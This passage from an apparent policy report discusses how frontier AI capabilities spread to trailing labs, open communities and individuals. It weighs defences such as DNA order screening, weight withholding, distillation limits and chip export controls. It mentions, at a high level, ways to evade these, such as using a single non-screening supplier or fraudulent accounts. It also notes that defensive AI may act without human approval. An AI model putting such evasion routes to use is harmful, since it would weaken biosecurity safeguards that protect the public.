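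Defensive AI brings its own risks. Pilz and colleagues point out that it may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. Protecting people from manipulation by AI could mean monitoring their private messages.

In biology, the lag is unknown, and AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other capabilities. Even a lag of eight months would be shorter than the development of the first Covid-19 vaccines, which was exceptionally fast at about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Better models may not make up the difference. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

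Biological defences therefore have to be in place before the capability spreads, and should not depend on knowing which disease to expect. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which suppliers check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. These measures make it harder to turn knowledge into a weapon, whichever model supplied the knowledge. The trial with 153 novices supports this approach, since most participants failed at the laboratory work even with a language model's help. However, a malicious customer can evade screening by finding a single supplier that does not check orders.

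### Which followers each policy reaches

| Policy | Well-funded trailing labs | Small labs and open communities | Individuals and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on large companies | Those above the spending or revenue limit | No | No |
| Testing with enhancements before release | If they test their own models | Through the base models they download | Through the models they download |
| Withholding weights | Hardly, since they train their own models | Yes, for future models | Yes, for future models |
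| Limits on using closed models | Partly, since some use fraudulent accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against distillation | Yes | Little, since they can use open teachers | Hardly |
| Export controls on chips | Yes, in countries under the controls | Little | Hardly |
| Repairing software and screening DNA orders | Yes, against misuse | Yes, against misuse | Yes, against misuse |

Governments have the most options for dealing with well-funded trailing labs, but many of those labs are in China. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. Enforcing them against a company with no American offices would be harder, especially if it only publishes weights for others to host.

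If developers test what a model could do with cheap enhancements before they publish its weights, small labs that build on the model can keep experimenting without having to run the most expensive safety tests themselves.

Almost every policy in the table comes too late for individuals who already have the weights. Patching software and screening DNA orders can still stop some of them from causing harm, even if governments have not found them.
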